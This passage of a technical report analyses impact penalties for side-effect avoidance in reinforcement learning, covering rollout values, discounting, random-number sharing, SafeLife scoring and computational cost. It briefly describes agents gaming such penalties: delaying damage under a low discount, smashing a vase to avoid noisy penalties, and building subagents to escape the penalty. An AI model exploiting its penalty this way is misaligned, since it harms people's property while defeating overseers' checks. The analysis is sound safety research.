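and compare $RV_r(y_0)$ with $RV_r(x_0)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value at step 0 has a weight of 0.1, the value at step 1 has a weight of 0.09, and so on. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so a rollout value is on the same scale as an ordinary one. This $\gamma$ need not match the discount inside the value functions, such as reachability's $\gamma_r$.

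For the vase on the belt, the actual path gives

$$RV(x_0) = 0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$$

On the baseline path the value is always 1, so $RV(y_0) = 1$ and the penalty is 0.81. This is $0.9^2$, because the loss starts at step 2 and is permanent. In general, a permanent loss of size $D$ that begins $m$ steps after the action adds $\gamma^m D$ to the penalty.

The full deviation measure covers every auxiliary function:

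$$d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}) = \sum_r w_r \, f\big(RV_r(y_0) - RV_r(x_0)\big)$$

Here $w_r$ is the weight of each function, and $f$ either takes the absolute value or keeps only decreases. Relative reachability uses one auxiliary function per state, and its value is how reachable that state is. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* similarly penalizes only decreases, averaging the negative changes across several Q-value functions.

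Because $f$ comes after the sum over time, gains and losses in the same auxiliary value can cancel. Suppose the agent runs a pump far beyond its normal speed. One auxiliary value is 0.9 above the baseline at step 0, but 0.1 below it from step 1 onwards because the pump has worn out. The gain contributes $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ to the rollout value. The loss has a total weight of 0.9, so it subtracts $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The two rollout values are equal and the penalty is zero, despite the permanent damage.

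Stuart Armstrong proposed a stricter version that applies $f$ at every step before adding up. With absolute differences, and with the factor $1-\gamma$ included to keep the scale the same, it is

$$(1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \big|V_r(y_k) - V_r(x_k)\big|$$

For the pump this gives $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$. If $f$ counts only decreases, the result is 0.09, while the comparison of rollout values still gives zero. Armstrong's version never gives a smaller penalty than the rollout value does, and the two agree whenever the difference between the paths keeps the same sign. (Armstrong introduced it while studying agents that build other agents to escape the penalty.)

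The table below applies all four methods to the examples so far, plus a vase that takes six steps to break. It uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and absolute differences. The final step is $k = 4$ for the two methods that need one, and the other two add up the whole future.

| Effect on one auxiliary value | Final step only | Larger of first and final step | Rollout value | Difference at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
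| Vase breaks at step 2: loss of 1 from then on | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Vase breaks at step 6: loss of 1 from then on | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Blocked corridor: loss of 1 at steps 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Rolling trolley: loss of 1 at steps 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Worn-out pump: gain of 0.9 at step 0, then loss of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 |

The rollout value misses only the pump, and Armstrong's version misses none of the five. Both would also miss the six-step vase if the program stopped simulating at step 4, so their advantage in that case depends on the horizon.

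Taking the larger of the first-step and final-step values gives the blocked corridor the same penalty as the broken vase, although the corridor is clear again after three steps. The rollout value gives it about a third as much, which seems closer to how people would judge the two. But if the corridor is a fire escape, even a brief blockage may matter a great deal, and averaging over the whole future gives it only a small penalty.

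Armstrong's version seems safer where gains and losses might cancel, but the program has to compare matching steps of two particular futures. A rollout value depends on a single state, so the program can compute it once and store it. Random events make the matching harder. If a coin toss in each simulation sets an auxiliary value to 0 or 1, two independent simulations will differ about half the time even when the agent has done nothing.

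A builder who is unsure which penalty to use can record $V_r(x_k)$ and $V_r(y_k)$ for every simulated step during testing. All four penalties can be computed from these values, so comparing them on the recorded actions takes no further simulation. If the penalties for an action differ greatly, its effects are late, brief or mixed.

### Computing the rollout value one step at a time

The sum in the rollout value has infinitely many terms, but in a deterministic world the program doesn't have to add them one by one. Let $I(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ after one step of the default policy. Separating the first term of the sum gives

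$$RV_r(x_0) = (1-\gamma)V_r(x_0) + \gamma\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k V_r(x_{k+1})\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the rollout value of $x_1$, which is $I(x_0)$. So for any state $s$,

$$RV_r(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V_r(s) + \gamma\, RV_r(I(s))$$

The calculation for the vase works backwards from the breakage. Once the vase has broken, the rollout value is 0. One step earlier, it is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$. One step before that, just after the agent has put the vase on the belt, it is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, as before. In the baseline, the vase stays where it is, so its rollout value satisfies $RV = 0.1 + 0.9\,RV$, which gives $RV = 1$.

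Anyone who copies the formula from the paper will get something else. Krakovna and colleagues print the recursion as

$$RV_r(s) = (1-\gamma)\big(V_r(s) + \gamma\, RV_r(I(s))\big)$$

which multiplies the second term by an extra $1-\gamma$ and contradicts their own definition a few lines earlier. With the printed version, the rollout value of the vase on the belt is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.109$. The baseline's is $0.1/0.91 \approx 0.1099$. The penalty shrinks from 0.81 to about 0.0009.

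A larger $\beta$ can't repair this. The extra factor in effect replaces the discount factor $\gamma$ with $\gamma(1-\gamma)$, or 0.09 instead of 0.9. Under the printed recursion, breaking the vase two steps later therefore carries only 0.81% of the penalty for breaking it at once, instead of the correct 81%. A $\beta$ large enough to restore the delayed penalty would make the penalty for immediate effects a hundred times too large. A larger $\gamma$ doesn't help either, because $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ is never more than 1/4. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99, which should give delayed effects more weight, lowers the product to about 0.01, so they add almost nothing to the penalty.

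The paper's recursion for the unreachability measure has a similar fault. The definition in the paper is one minus a discounted average of how reachable each baseline state is from the matching actual state. Working from that definition, the recursion should be

$$d(x_0; y_0) = (1-\gamma)\big(1 - R(x_0; y_0)\big) + \gamma\, d\big(I(x_0); I(y_0)\big)$$

The printed formula has $R$ where $1-R$ should be, and again multiplies the last term by an extra $1-\gamma$. If the agent does nothing and the two paths are identical, the penalty should be 0, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the printed formula gives about 0.11. If every baseline state is out of reach, the penalty should be 1, but the printed formula gives 0.

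These are probably misprints, since the definitions are sound and the same pages contain another slip, a sum over $t$ whose discount has the exponent $k$. We can't tell from the published results which formula the experiments used, because Krakovna and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for every penalty and environment, trying values from 0.1 to 300. Anyone implementing the penalty should work from the definitions and test any borrowed code.

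The vase example is a convenient test because the correct penalty is 0.81. Another is a world where nothing moves unless the agent acts. There $I(s) = s$, so the correct recursion gives $RV_r(s) = V_r(s)$ and the same penalty as the single-step comparison. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the printed recursion would return only about 11% of $V_r(s)$.

Krakovna and colleagues state their recursions only for deterministic environments. Their implementation also assumes determinism, which fails in the environment with an off-switch, so they reported no results there for the stepwise baseline. The recursion for the rollout value extends to random environments if the program replaces $RV_r(I(s))$ with its average over the possible next states. This gives the expected rollout value, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For Armstrong's version, it matters whether the program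 averages before or after taking the absolute value, because the absolute value of an average difference can be much smaller than the average absolute difference.

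## Choosing how long and how often to simulate

The sum in the rollout value never ends, so a program that adds it up term by term has to stop somewhere. If it stops after step $K$, the weights it has used add up to

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma^k = 1-\gamma^{K+1}$$

and it ignores a share $\gamma^{K+1}$ of the total. Covering 95% of the weight takes $\ln 0.05/\ln\gamma$ steps, rounded up, which is 29 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 299 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A good approximation is $3/(1-\gamma)$.

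Stopping the simulation early can shrink the penalty a lot, even when the harm happens well before the last simulated step. If the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the simulation stops at step 4, the actual path still contributes 0.19, but the baseline path contributes $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$ instead of 1. The penalty is then 0.22, when it should be 0.81.

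A simple fix is to assume that the last simulated value continues forever, which adds $\gamma^{K+1}V_r(x_K)$ to one path and $\gamma^{K+1}V_r(y_K)$ to the other. This restores the 0.81. The fix is exact if both worlds have stopped changing by step $K$, but it treats a temporary disturbance as permanent. If the agent blocks a corridor for steps 0 to 2 and the simulation stops at step 2, the penalty becomes 1 instead of 0.27. The penalty also still omits harm that begins after the simulation stops.

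### What a discount does to late harm

A longer simulation can't restore weight that the discount removes. The table gives the untruncated penalty for a loss of 1 in one auxiliary value.

| | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to cover 95% of the weight | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Penalty for a loss at step 0 only | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Penalty for a permanent loss from step 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
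| Penalty for a permanent loss from step 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Penalty for a permanent loss from step 300 | almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

Raising $\gamma$ protects against late harm, but it requires longer rollouts and leaves brief harm almost unpenalized. A designer who cares about both kinds of harm can keep Turner's immediate comparison alongside the rollout.

A low discount factor also gives the agent an incentive to delay damage. Suppose the agent can clear its path by putting the vase on a short belt, where it breaks after 2 steps, or on a long one, where it breaks after 30. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the penalties are 0.81 and 0.04, so the agent has a reason to choose the long belt even though the vase breaks either way.

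The discount applies per step, and steps can be very short. For a robot that acts ten times a second, $\gamma = 0.99$ covers about 30 seconds. If that robot switches off a cool box and the shopping spoils an hour later, the harm occurs at step 36,000 and has effectively no weight. Giving it half weight would take a $\gamma$ of about 0.99998 and a rollout of roughly 156,000 steps. It is safer to first decide how late a harm should still count, in minutes or days, and then calculate $\gamma$ from that.

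Turner and colleagues simulated to time step 9 in episodes that lasted at most 20 steps. At their discount factor of 0.996, a rollout value would need 748 steps to cover 95% of its weight, and steps 0 to 9 would cover about 4%. Comparing only the final step avoids that problem, but stopping at step 9 in an environment where effects take longer to appear would produce a penalty that misses most delayed effects.

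### Noise that doesn't cancel

Randomness is a separate problem. Suppose a passing lorry shakes a shelf during the rollout, and a vase on the shelf falls with probability 0.5 whatever task the agent is doing. One auxiliary function equals 1 if the vase is intact at the end and 0 if it is broken. The agent's action has no effect on the vase, so the penalty should be 0.

If the program runs each branch once with its own random draws, the two futures end differently half the time, so the expected false penalty is 0.5. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* notes in a footnote that in a random world, the stepwise penalty mixes the agent's impact with the environment's randomness.

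A learning agent can normally tolerate random errors in its reward, because it averages over many episodes and errors in opposite directions cancel. The absolute value in the penalty makes every error positive, so they don't cancel. If the penalty counts only decreases, the false penalty halves to 0.25 but doesn't disappear. Adding more auxiliary functions doesn't help either, because each one adds its own positive error.

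The false penalty can even lead the agent to break things. Suppose the lorry is still five steps away and the agent could smash the vase now. Smashing it compares a broken vase with one that survives half the time, so the expected penalty is 0.5, the same as for leaving the vase alone. After that, the vase is broken in both futures and the penalty is 0. If the agent leaves the vase alone and carries on with its task, it incurs an expected 0.5 at every step until the lorry has passed, or 2.5 in all. Smashing the vase is cheaper. (So is tying it to the shelf, which people would mind less, but it is still interference.)

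The single-step comparison has much less of this noise because, before the lorry arrives, the value of the state is an average over both outcomes and is the same in both branches. Simulating past the lorry's arrival replaces that average with one randomly sampled outcome.

Averaging brings the noise back down. If the program runs each branch $n$ times, averages the values within each branch and only then takes the absolute difference, the expected false penalty is

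$$\frac{1}{4^n}\binom{2n}{n} \approx \frac{0.56}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is about 0.06 for $n = 100$ and 0.02 for $n = 1{,}000$. Halving it takes four times as many simulations, and reaching 0.01 takes about 3,200 per branch. A program that instead averages the absolute differences of the individual pairs will return 0.5 however many pairs it runs.

A builder can measure this noise by running the same branch as both the actual path and the baseline, with independent draws, so that any resulting penalty is false. If that penalty is close to the one for the smallest harm that matters, $n$ is too small.

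### Using the same random draws in both futures

The program can often do far better by reusing the random numbers. If the lorry shakes the shelf equally hard in both futures, the vase falls in both or in neither, and the false penalty is exactly 0 with a single pair of simulations. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the average difference over $n$ pairs, which in terms of the two values $X$ and $Y$ is

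$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\Big)$$

For the vase, each variance is 0.25. The covariance is 0 with independent draws and 0.25 with shared draws, so sharing draws removes all the variance of the difference.

Shared draws also help when the agent does have an effect. Suppose it loosens the shelf and raises the chance of a fall from 0.5 to 0.6. The simulator draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the vase falls if $u$ is below the chance of a fall. With a shared $u$, the two futures differ only when $u$ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, in which case the vase falls only in the future where the agent acted. The variance of the difference between the two outcomes is 0.09 per pair, compared with 0.49 for independent draws, so the program needs about a fifth as many simulations for the same precision.

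The gain from sharing random draws can be much larger when a single action has little effect on a very random world. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, replayed single steps of a simulated forest fire with and without one firefighting agent's intervention to measure how much burning it had prevented. Across 32 saved moments, the variance of that measurement was 934 times larger with independent draws than with shared ones. Treating a cell can never increase burning in this simulator, yet 47% of the measurements with independent draws were negative, compared with none of those with shared draws.

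To share draws, the builder needs a simulator that can save and restore the state of its random number generator along with everything else. That isn't quite enough, because an ordinary generator produces a fixed sequence and each draw takes the next number in it. Suppose the simulator draws a number for wheel slip each time the robot moves, then another for the lorry. In the no-op branch the robot stays still, so the lorry gets the number that was used for wheel slip in the other branch. From then on, the two branches use different numbers for the same events, and the false penalty returns.

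The test from the previous section, where the agent takes the no-op and the penalty should be 0, can miss this bug because both branches then request the same random numbers in the same order. A better test is to have the agent take an action that uses a random number but can't affect anything the penalty measures, such as driving a short way across an empty floor.

Buffalo and colleagues describe the same fault in epidemic models. If a vaccine saves the first person from infection, the program no longer draws an incubation time for that person, so the second person's infection depends on a different random number. Modellers have tried giving each type of event its own sequence, but numbers can still shift within a type. Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "lorry, shelf 2, step 40". The same event then has the same number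 in both futures, whatever else has happened.

The modeller has to decide which events count as the same in both simulated futures. Buffalo and colleagues imagine a patient who sees one health worker in the first future and a different one in the second. The random draw that determines infection could be tied to the appointment, in which case both futures share it, or to the pair of people, in which case they don't. This choice can't be automated, because it depends on what the modeller takes the randomness to represent.

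Outside a simulator, nobody can replay the random events that followed the agent's real action. If a gust of wind tips the vase just after the agent acts, and the simulated baseline has no gust, the penalty will count the fall as impact. The builder can avoid this by simulating both the action and the no-op before the agent acts. Another option is to learn a model that predicts how the observed events would have changed under a different action. *Look Back* (2026) uses such models to separate the effect of an action from luck in the environment. Its estimates are unbiased if the counterfactual predictions are exact, and otherwise their bias is bounded by the model's error.

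### When the futures drift apart anyway

Shared draws work as long as the two futures stay similar. In a chaotic world, a tiny difference grows until the futures resemble each other only in general character. The lorry may then arrive at a different time in one future than in the other, or not at all, so its shared random number no longer affects both vases in the same way. The covariance falls towards 0, and the program needs roughly as many simulations as it would with independent draws.

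Moghaddasi's longer replays suggest that the advantage can fade quickly. When each replay ran to the end of the episode, at most 100 steps, sixteen replays per action gave an estimate about as large as its noise, even with shared draws. In one case, 256 replays were too few to rank an agent's twenty possible actions. The paper doesn't isolate the cause, but small fires spread and the eight agents react to what they see, so one early difference can change a great deal. Another possible cause is that most actions have little effect. In many of the cases tested, all twenty actions gave identical results in every replay.

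Mismatched random numbers between rollouts can look much like chaos, so a builder should rule them out first. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) separates the two effects in disease models and warns that random-number noise makes some chaotic-looking outcomes seem more frequent than they are.

If the divergence is real, the details of two futures will differ at any given moment whatever the agent does, like the weather in Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison. Comparing matched moments is therefore the wrong measurement, and the alternative is to compare what each future is like on average.

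### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) bases its side-effect score on that idea. SafeLife is a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. These rules produce patterns that stay still, oscillate or travel across the board.

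The agent walks around the board, adding and removing living cells. It earns reward for removing red cells or building patterns on blue squares, and a little more for reaching the exit. The test is whether it leaves the green patterns alone, even though they don't affect its reward. These patterns are easily wrecked, and the agent can disturb one just by walking past, because the cells around the agent freeze. Some boards also have spawners, which create yellow cells at random.

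If an episode lasts $t$ steps, the score compares two futures in the following way:

1. Start a copy of the board from its initial state and run it for $t$ steps without the agent.
2. Run that copy for another 1,000 steps and record every state.
3. Run the real board for 1,000 steps after the agent's last action and record those states too.
4. For each colour of cell and each square, work out the fraction of the 1,000 states in which the square held a living cell of that colour.
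5. Measure how far apart the two maps of fractions are.

In this report's terms, this is an initial inaction baseline with a long rollout at the end and no discount. If a green pattern dies 300 steps after the agent has finished, the loss still counts in 700 of the 1,000 states, or 70% of its full weight. A rollout value with $\gamma = 0.99$ would give the loss 5% of its full weight.

Averaging over many states removes differences that don't matter. The simplest oscillator, the blinker, is a row of three live cells that switches between horizontal and vertical at every step. If the agent delays a blinker by one step, its orientation differs from the baseline's at every step. But over 1,000 steps, the centre cell is always alive and each of the four cells around it is alive half the time, with or without the delay, so the blinker adds nothing to the score.

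Step 5 uses the earth-mover distance, the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving living cells. Moving a cell by $\ell$ squares, counted along rows and columns, adds $\tanh(\ell/5)$ to the distance. A move of one square adds about 0.2 and a move of five adds about 0.76. A very long move adds nearly 1, about as much as creating or deleting a cell. A slightly displaced pattern therefore scores much lower than a destroyed one. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) give a rule of thumb that disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

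The 1,000 states come from a single run of each future, whereas the vase calculation above averaged many separate runs. Using one long run assumes that the world is ergodic, meaning that the average over time in one run matches the average over many independent runs. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that SafeLife is close enough to ergodic. When left alone, its patterns either settle into still or oscillating forms or keep dying and regrowing on timescales far shorter than 1,000 steps, and rare structures that would distort the average are unlikely on the small board.

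The vase on the shelf violates this assumption. Once the lorry has passed, the vase stays either whole or broken for the rest of the run. A thousand states from one run therefore provide only one sample of whether it breaks, and the expected false penalty stays near 0.5. A builder can use one long run for things that recover, such as traffic or footprints on a lawn, but needs many separate runs for anything that chance can break permanently.

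Even in SafeLife, some noise remains. Two runs without the agent have a distance of 0 on a board without randomness, but with spawners they differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. A board with 40 of those cells would therefore score about 4 if the agent did nothing, the same as if it had disturbed one green pattern. The noise falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states. Wainwright and Eckersley report the yellow cells separately and base the safety score on the green ones, which random changes normally don't reach because walls enclose the spawners.

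They say this baseline takes a lot of computation and think it makes most sense at the end of an episode. Episodes can last 1,000 steps, so one score can require simulating 2,000 steps of the board without the agent and 1,000 more of the board the agent left behind. That is practical once per episode, but calculating a penalty after every action would take many times more computation.

Wainwright and Eckersley keep the score out of training partly because of the computation it requires, and partly because an agent trained on it would learn to protect whatever the test measures. A good result would then no longer be evidence that the agent avoids side effects in general. They also consider a full simulation of the environment unsuitable for training, though they think agents that learn their own approximate simulator are worth investigating. For training, they used a much simpler penalty based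 on the starting state.

Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* later opened the benchmark to outside competitors on a site run by the software company Weights & Biases. The formula in Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* gives up to 75 points for the task and 25 for speed, then subtracts 200 times the side-effect score. A side-effect score of 0.1 therefore removes 20 points, nearly as much as the maximum for speed.

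## Counting and reducing the computational cost

Unlike SafeLife's side-effect score, a penalty used in training needs a comparison after every action. This requires a model that predicts what happens under the default policy, simulated steps, and value estimates for the states those steps reach. Reducing the work for one of these often doesn't reduce it for the others. For example, shortening the rollouts doesn't help a builder who has no model to run.

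### What the model has to predict

Inaction rollouts need only a partial model that predicts what follows a no-op, because the real environment supplies $s_{t+1}$ after the agent acts. Turner and colleagues used gridworlds with four moves and a no-op, where a complete table of outcomes is five times as large as a table of no-op outcomes.

Comparing whole policies requires the complete table, because the agent's policy may choose any action, and so does scoring actions before taking them. With five actions and a horizon of $K = 9$, a planner that simulates each action followed by nine no-ops runs 50 steps before the agent moves. Turner and colleagues' planners looked nine actions ahead, which allows $5^9$, or almost two million, sequences of actions. In a small grid, many of those sequences reach the same states, so a program can store results instead of recomputing them.

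The initial inaction baseline takes much less computation, though it can lead to offsetting. The method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* runs the default policy alongside the agent from the start of the episode, so finding the baseline state takes one simulated step per real step. In a deterministic world that always starts the same way, the program can simulate the idle episode once and reuse it throughout training.

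### Counting the simulated steps

For each real step, the stepwise baseline simulates one no-op to find the baseline state and then $K$ steps along each of the two paths, for a total of $2K+1$ simulated steps. With $K = 9$, the total is 19.

In their later SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues trained most agents for 5 million steps. Their penalty used no rollouts. Adding nine-step rollouts to every step of such a run would take 95 million simulated steps. With $K = 298$, which covers 95% of the weight at $\gamma = 0.99$, each real step would need 597 simulated steps, and the whole run would need about 3 billion. (These totals and the other step counts in this section are this report's calculations.) At a hypothetical speed of 10,000 simulated steps a second, the shorter rollouts would add under three hours to training, and the longer ones would add about three and a half days.

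Turner and colleagues applied the penalty only in the last 3.9 million steps, after preparing the value estimates. Counting only those steps gives totals of 74 million and 2.3 billion. In a random world, running each branch 100 times to reduce noise would multiply the work by about 100.

### Counting the value estimates

Exact relative reachability requires a table with a number for every pair of states. Suppose a robot moves among 25 squares in a room with ten vases, each of which is whole or broken. The room has $25 \times 2^{10} = 25{,}600$ states and about 655 million pairs. An eleventh vase doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of pairs. Updating the table also takes a lot of computation, because each time Krakovna and colleagues' agent moves, the program updates every pair of states that the move connects.

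Attainable utility needs one value function per auxiliary reward. With 30 auxiliary functions and five actions, the same room takes 3.84 million table entries. SafeLife has billions of states, so neither kind of table is feasible there. Turner and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate the Q-values.

The program also has to look up the value of each auxiliary function at every state in the rollouts. Two rollouts with $K = 9$ contain 20 states, so 30 auxiliary functions require 600 value estimates per real step. Exact relative reachability would require 512,000 values per step in the room with ten vases.

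Whether simulation or value estimation takes longer depends on the simulator. If a simulated step and a value estimate each take 0.1 milliseconds, the 19 steps take about 2 milliseconds and the 600 estimates take 60. Halving either the horizon or the number of auxiliary functions would reduce the total, but a shorter horizon could miss late effects. If a physics simulator needs 50 milliseconds per step, the simulation takes 950 milliseconds, and cutting auxiliary functions saves comparatively little time. It helps to time both operations before choosing an approximation.

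Comparing only the final states reduces the number of estimates from 600 to 60, but the program still has to simulate every step to reach those states.

### Reusing the last rollout

In a deterministic world the program can avoid almost half of the simulation. After the agent reaches $s_{t+1}$, the program simulates the default policy from there and obtains the path $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_K$. The agent then takes another action. The new baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at $s_{t+1}$, which is $x_1$. So the program already has most of the new baseline path:

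$$y_0 = x_1, \quad y_1 = x_2, \quad \dots, \quad y_{K-1} = x_K$$

The program simulates one more step to get $y_K$ and $K$ steps along the new actual path, for a total of $K+1$ new steps instead of $2K+1$. For 5 million real steps, this reduces the number of simulated steps from 95 million to 50 million with $K = 9$, and from about 3 billion to about 1.5 billion with $K = 298$. The program can also reuse the value estimates along the old path if the value functions haven't changed. If the agent takes the no-op, the two new paths are identical and the penalty is 0, so the program only has to extend the old path by one step.

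The trick works only if the baseline step and the rollout use the same policy. A driver whose baseline step is a no-op but whose rollouts follow the road can't use it, because steering produced $x_1$. In a random world, an old rollout is still a fair sample of the baseline future, but the new actual path must use the same random draws for the same events, or the noise returns.

The program can also stop a rollout early if one more no-op leaves the complete state unchanged, including any hidden counters. Every later state in that rollout will be the same, so the rest of the sum is the last value times the remaining weight. For the vase that breaks after two steps on the belt, the rollout then takes three simulated steps instead of 298, provided that everything else in the room is still.

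### Storing the rollout values

In a small deterministic world, the builder can store the rollout value of every state. The recursion $RV_r(s) = (1-\gamma)V_r(s) + \gamma RV_r(I(s))$ has no truncation error and needs only one simulated no-op per state, however long the agent trains. For the room with ten vases, that is 25,600 simulated steps. Each penalty then takes one lookup of the baseline state and two stored values per auxiliary function.

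The default future may run in a loop, so that the recursion never reaches a state with a known value. If the path returns to its starting state after $L$ steps, the solution is

$$RV_r(x_0) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^L}\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\gamma^k V_r(x_k)$$

If an auxiliary value is 1 when a SafeLife blinker is horizontal and 0 when it is vertical, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the rollout value is 0.53 from the horizontal state and 0.47 from the vertical one. The penalty for delaying the blinker by a step is therefore only about 0.05.

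Stored values go out of date while the agent is still learning $V_r$, but the no-op outcomes stay correct, so the table can be updated with arithmetic, without new simulation. The table also doesn't depend on $\beta$. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ for each penalty, and one table would work for all eight runs if the value functions were fixed in advance.

Larger worlds require an approximation. The recursion has the same form as the equation for an ordinary value function of the default policy, with $(1-\gamma)V_r(s)$ as the reward. A builder could therefore train a network to predict rollout values from no-op transitions, so that each penalty needs only one simulated step. If the two sides of the recursion disagree by up to $\varepsilon$, these errors can accumulate to as much as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the predicted rollout value, which is $100\varepsilon$ at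 $\gamma = 0.99$. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the auxiliary values changes the rollout value by only $\varepsilon$ at most, because the weights in a rollout add up to 1.

### Stopping at a random moment

The program can also replace the sum with a single state, chosen at random. After each state on the path, it stops with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise simulates another step. The number of steps $N$ then has a geometric distribution:

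$$P(N = k) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^k$$

These probabilities equal the weights in the rollout value, so the expected value of $V_r(x_N)$ is exactly $RV_r(x_0)$, without truncating the sum at a fixed horizon. The average rollout length is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. A truncated sum would take 298 steps and still omit 5% of the weight.

Both paths should use the same random stopping time $N$. Suppose a vase will break after two steps whatever the agent does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a path stops before the vase breaks 19% of the time. If the two paths stop independently, the vase is whole in one and broken in the other about 31% of the time, so the agent would incur an average penalty of 0.31 for a vase it never affected. With a shared $N$, the penalty is 0.

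Even then the method doesn't give the average that Krakovna and colleagues' penalty requires, because that penalty takes the absolute value after adding up the differences along the whole path. A random stop takes the absolute value at a single step, so averaging over stops gives Armstrong's stricter version, which adds up the absolute differences at every step. Both versions give 0.81 for the vase on the belt, but for the worn-out pump, whose early gain cancels its later loss, the random stop gives 0.18 on average and the rollout value gives 0. In a deterministic world, random stops give an unbiased estimate of Armstrong's version, but estimating the original requires averaging many signed differences before taking the absolute value. For the pump, doing this with 100 random stops reduces the false penalty to about 0.02, though in a deterministic world a single long rollout would have supplied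 all those values.

The table compares the options at $\gamma = 0.99$. The rows with reuse assume a deterministic world.

| Method | Simulated steps per real step | Over 5 million real steps | New value estimates per auxiliary function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over both paths to $K = 298$ | 597 | 3.0 billion | 598 |
| Same sum, reusing the last rollout | 299 | 1.5 billion | 300 |
| Final states at $K = 298$, reusing the last rollout | 299 | 1.5 billion | 2 |
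| Random stop | 199 on average | 1.0 billion | 2 |
| Random stop, reusing the last rollout | 149 on average | 0.75 billion | 2 |

Stopping rollouts at random makes the amount of computation vary between them. About one rollout in twenty runs past step 298, and if many simulations run in parallel, the others may have to wait for the longest. Capping the length brings the truncation error back.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* also treats the discount factor as a probability of continuing, but uses it to decide when to simulate. Its agent considers a hypothetical future task at the end of the current one, and at each earlier step with probability $1-\gamma$. A builder could similarly calculate an impact penalty on one random step in ten and multiply it by ten. This keeps the average penalty the same and reduces the 95 million simulated steps to 9.5 million. But the agent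 then receives rare, large penalties, which makes learning noisier, and the program can seldom reuse the previous step's rollout because it usually didn't run one. The errors average out only over many steps, so this method doesn't suit a planner that must compare particular actions immediately.

### Using fewer value functions

Turner and colleagues found that five random auxiliary functions were enough in their gridworlds, instead of the usual 30. That would cut the 600 value estimates per real step to 100. In SafeLife, they used one by default.

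Using fewer auxiliary reward functions makes the penalty more likely to miss a side effect. If a side effect changes only a tenth of the possible auxiliary values, a random set of 30 functions misses it about 4% of the time, while a set of five misses it about 59% of the time. The success with five suggests that the side effects in those gridworlds change most auxiliary values at once. Turner and colleagues similarly conclude that the values of different reward functions are correlated. Smaller or more distant effects may be harder to detect.

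Value functions also take time to learn. In SafeLife, the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. Turner and colleagues used the images it collected to train an encoder, a network that compresses each view into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. They then trained the Q-value network for another million steps and kept it fixed. The penalty therefore began 22% of the way into a 5-million-step run. They chose the encoder because Q-values for completely random rewards would have taken far too much experience to learn in such a large world.

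An agent that has done other jobs may already have suitable value functions. Turner and colleagues imagine training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using the Q-functions from those jobs as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious job. These Q-functions require no extra training, and they cover things people in the factory care about.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing relative reachability over a set of representative states instead of all states. With 100 representatives, the room with ten vases needs 2.56 million entries instead of 655 million. The penalty then omits damage that leaves those 100 states equally easy to reach.

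Another option is to compute each penalty from a fresh random sample of states. Relative reachability computes the loss of reachability for each state and then averages over states, so a random sample gives the right penalty on average if the individual rollout values are exact. (Sampling moments in time lacks this property because the rollout value sums over time before the loss is computed.) The program must still be able to estimate the reachability of any state it draws. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* does this with a universal value function approximator, a network that takes both the current state and a goal state as input. This avoids learning a separate value function for every goal, but the estimates may be poor for goals unlike those the network was trained on.

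### Replacing the simulator with a learned model

Outside games and test environments, a builder may have to learn a simulator from experience. Errors in a learned model matter more in a rollout than in a single-step comparison, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a model has a 1% chance per step of making a mistake that matters, a rollout has a 90% chance of being free of such mistakes after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 5% after 298.

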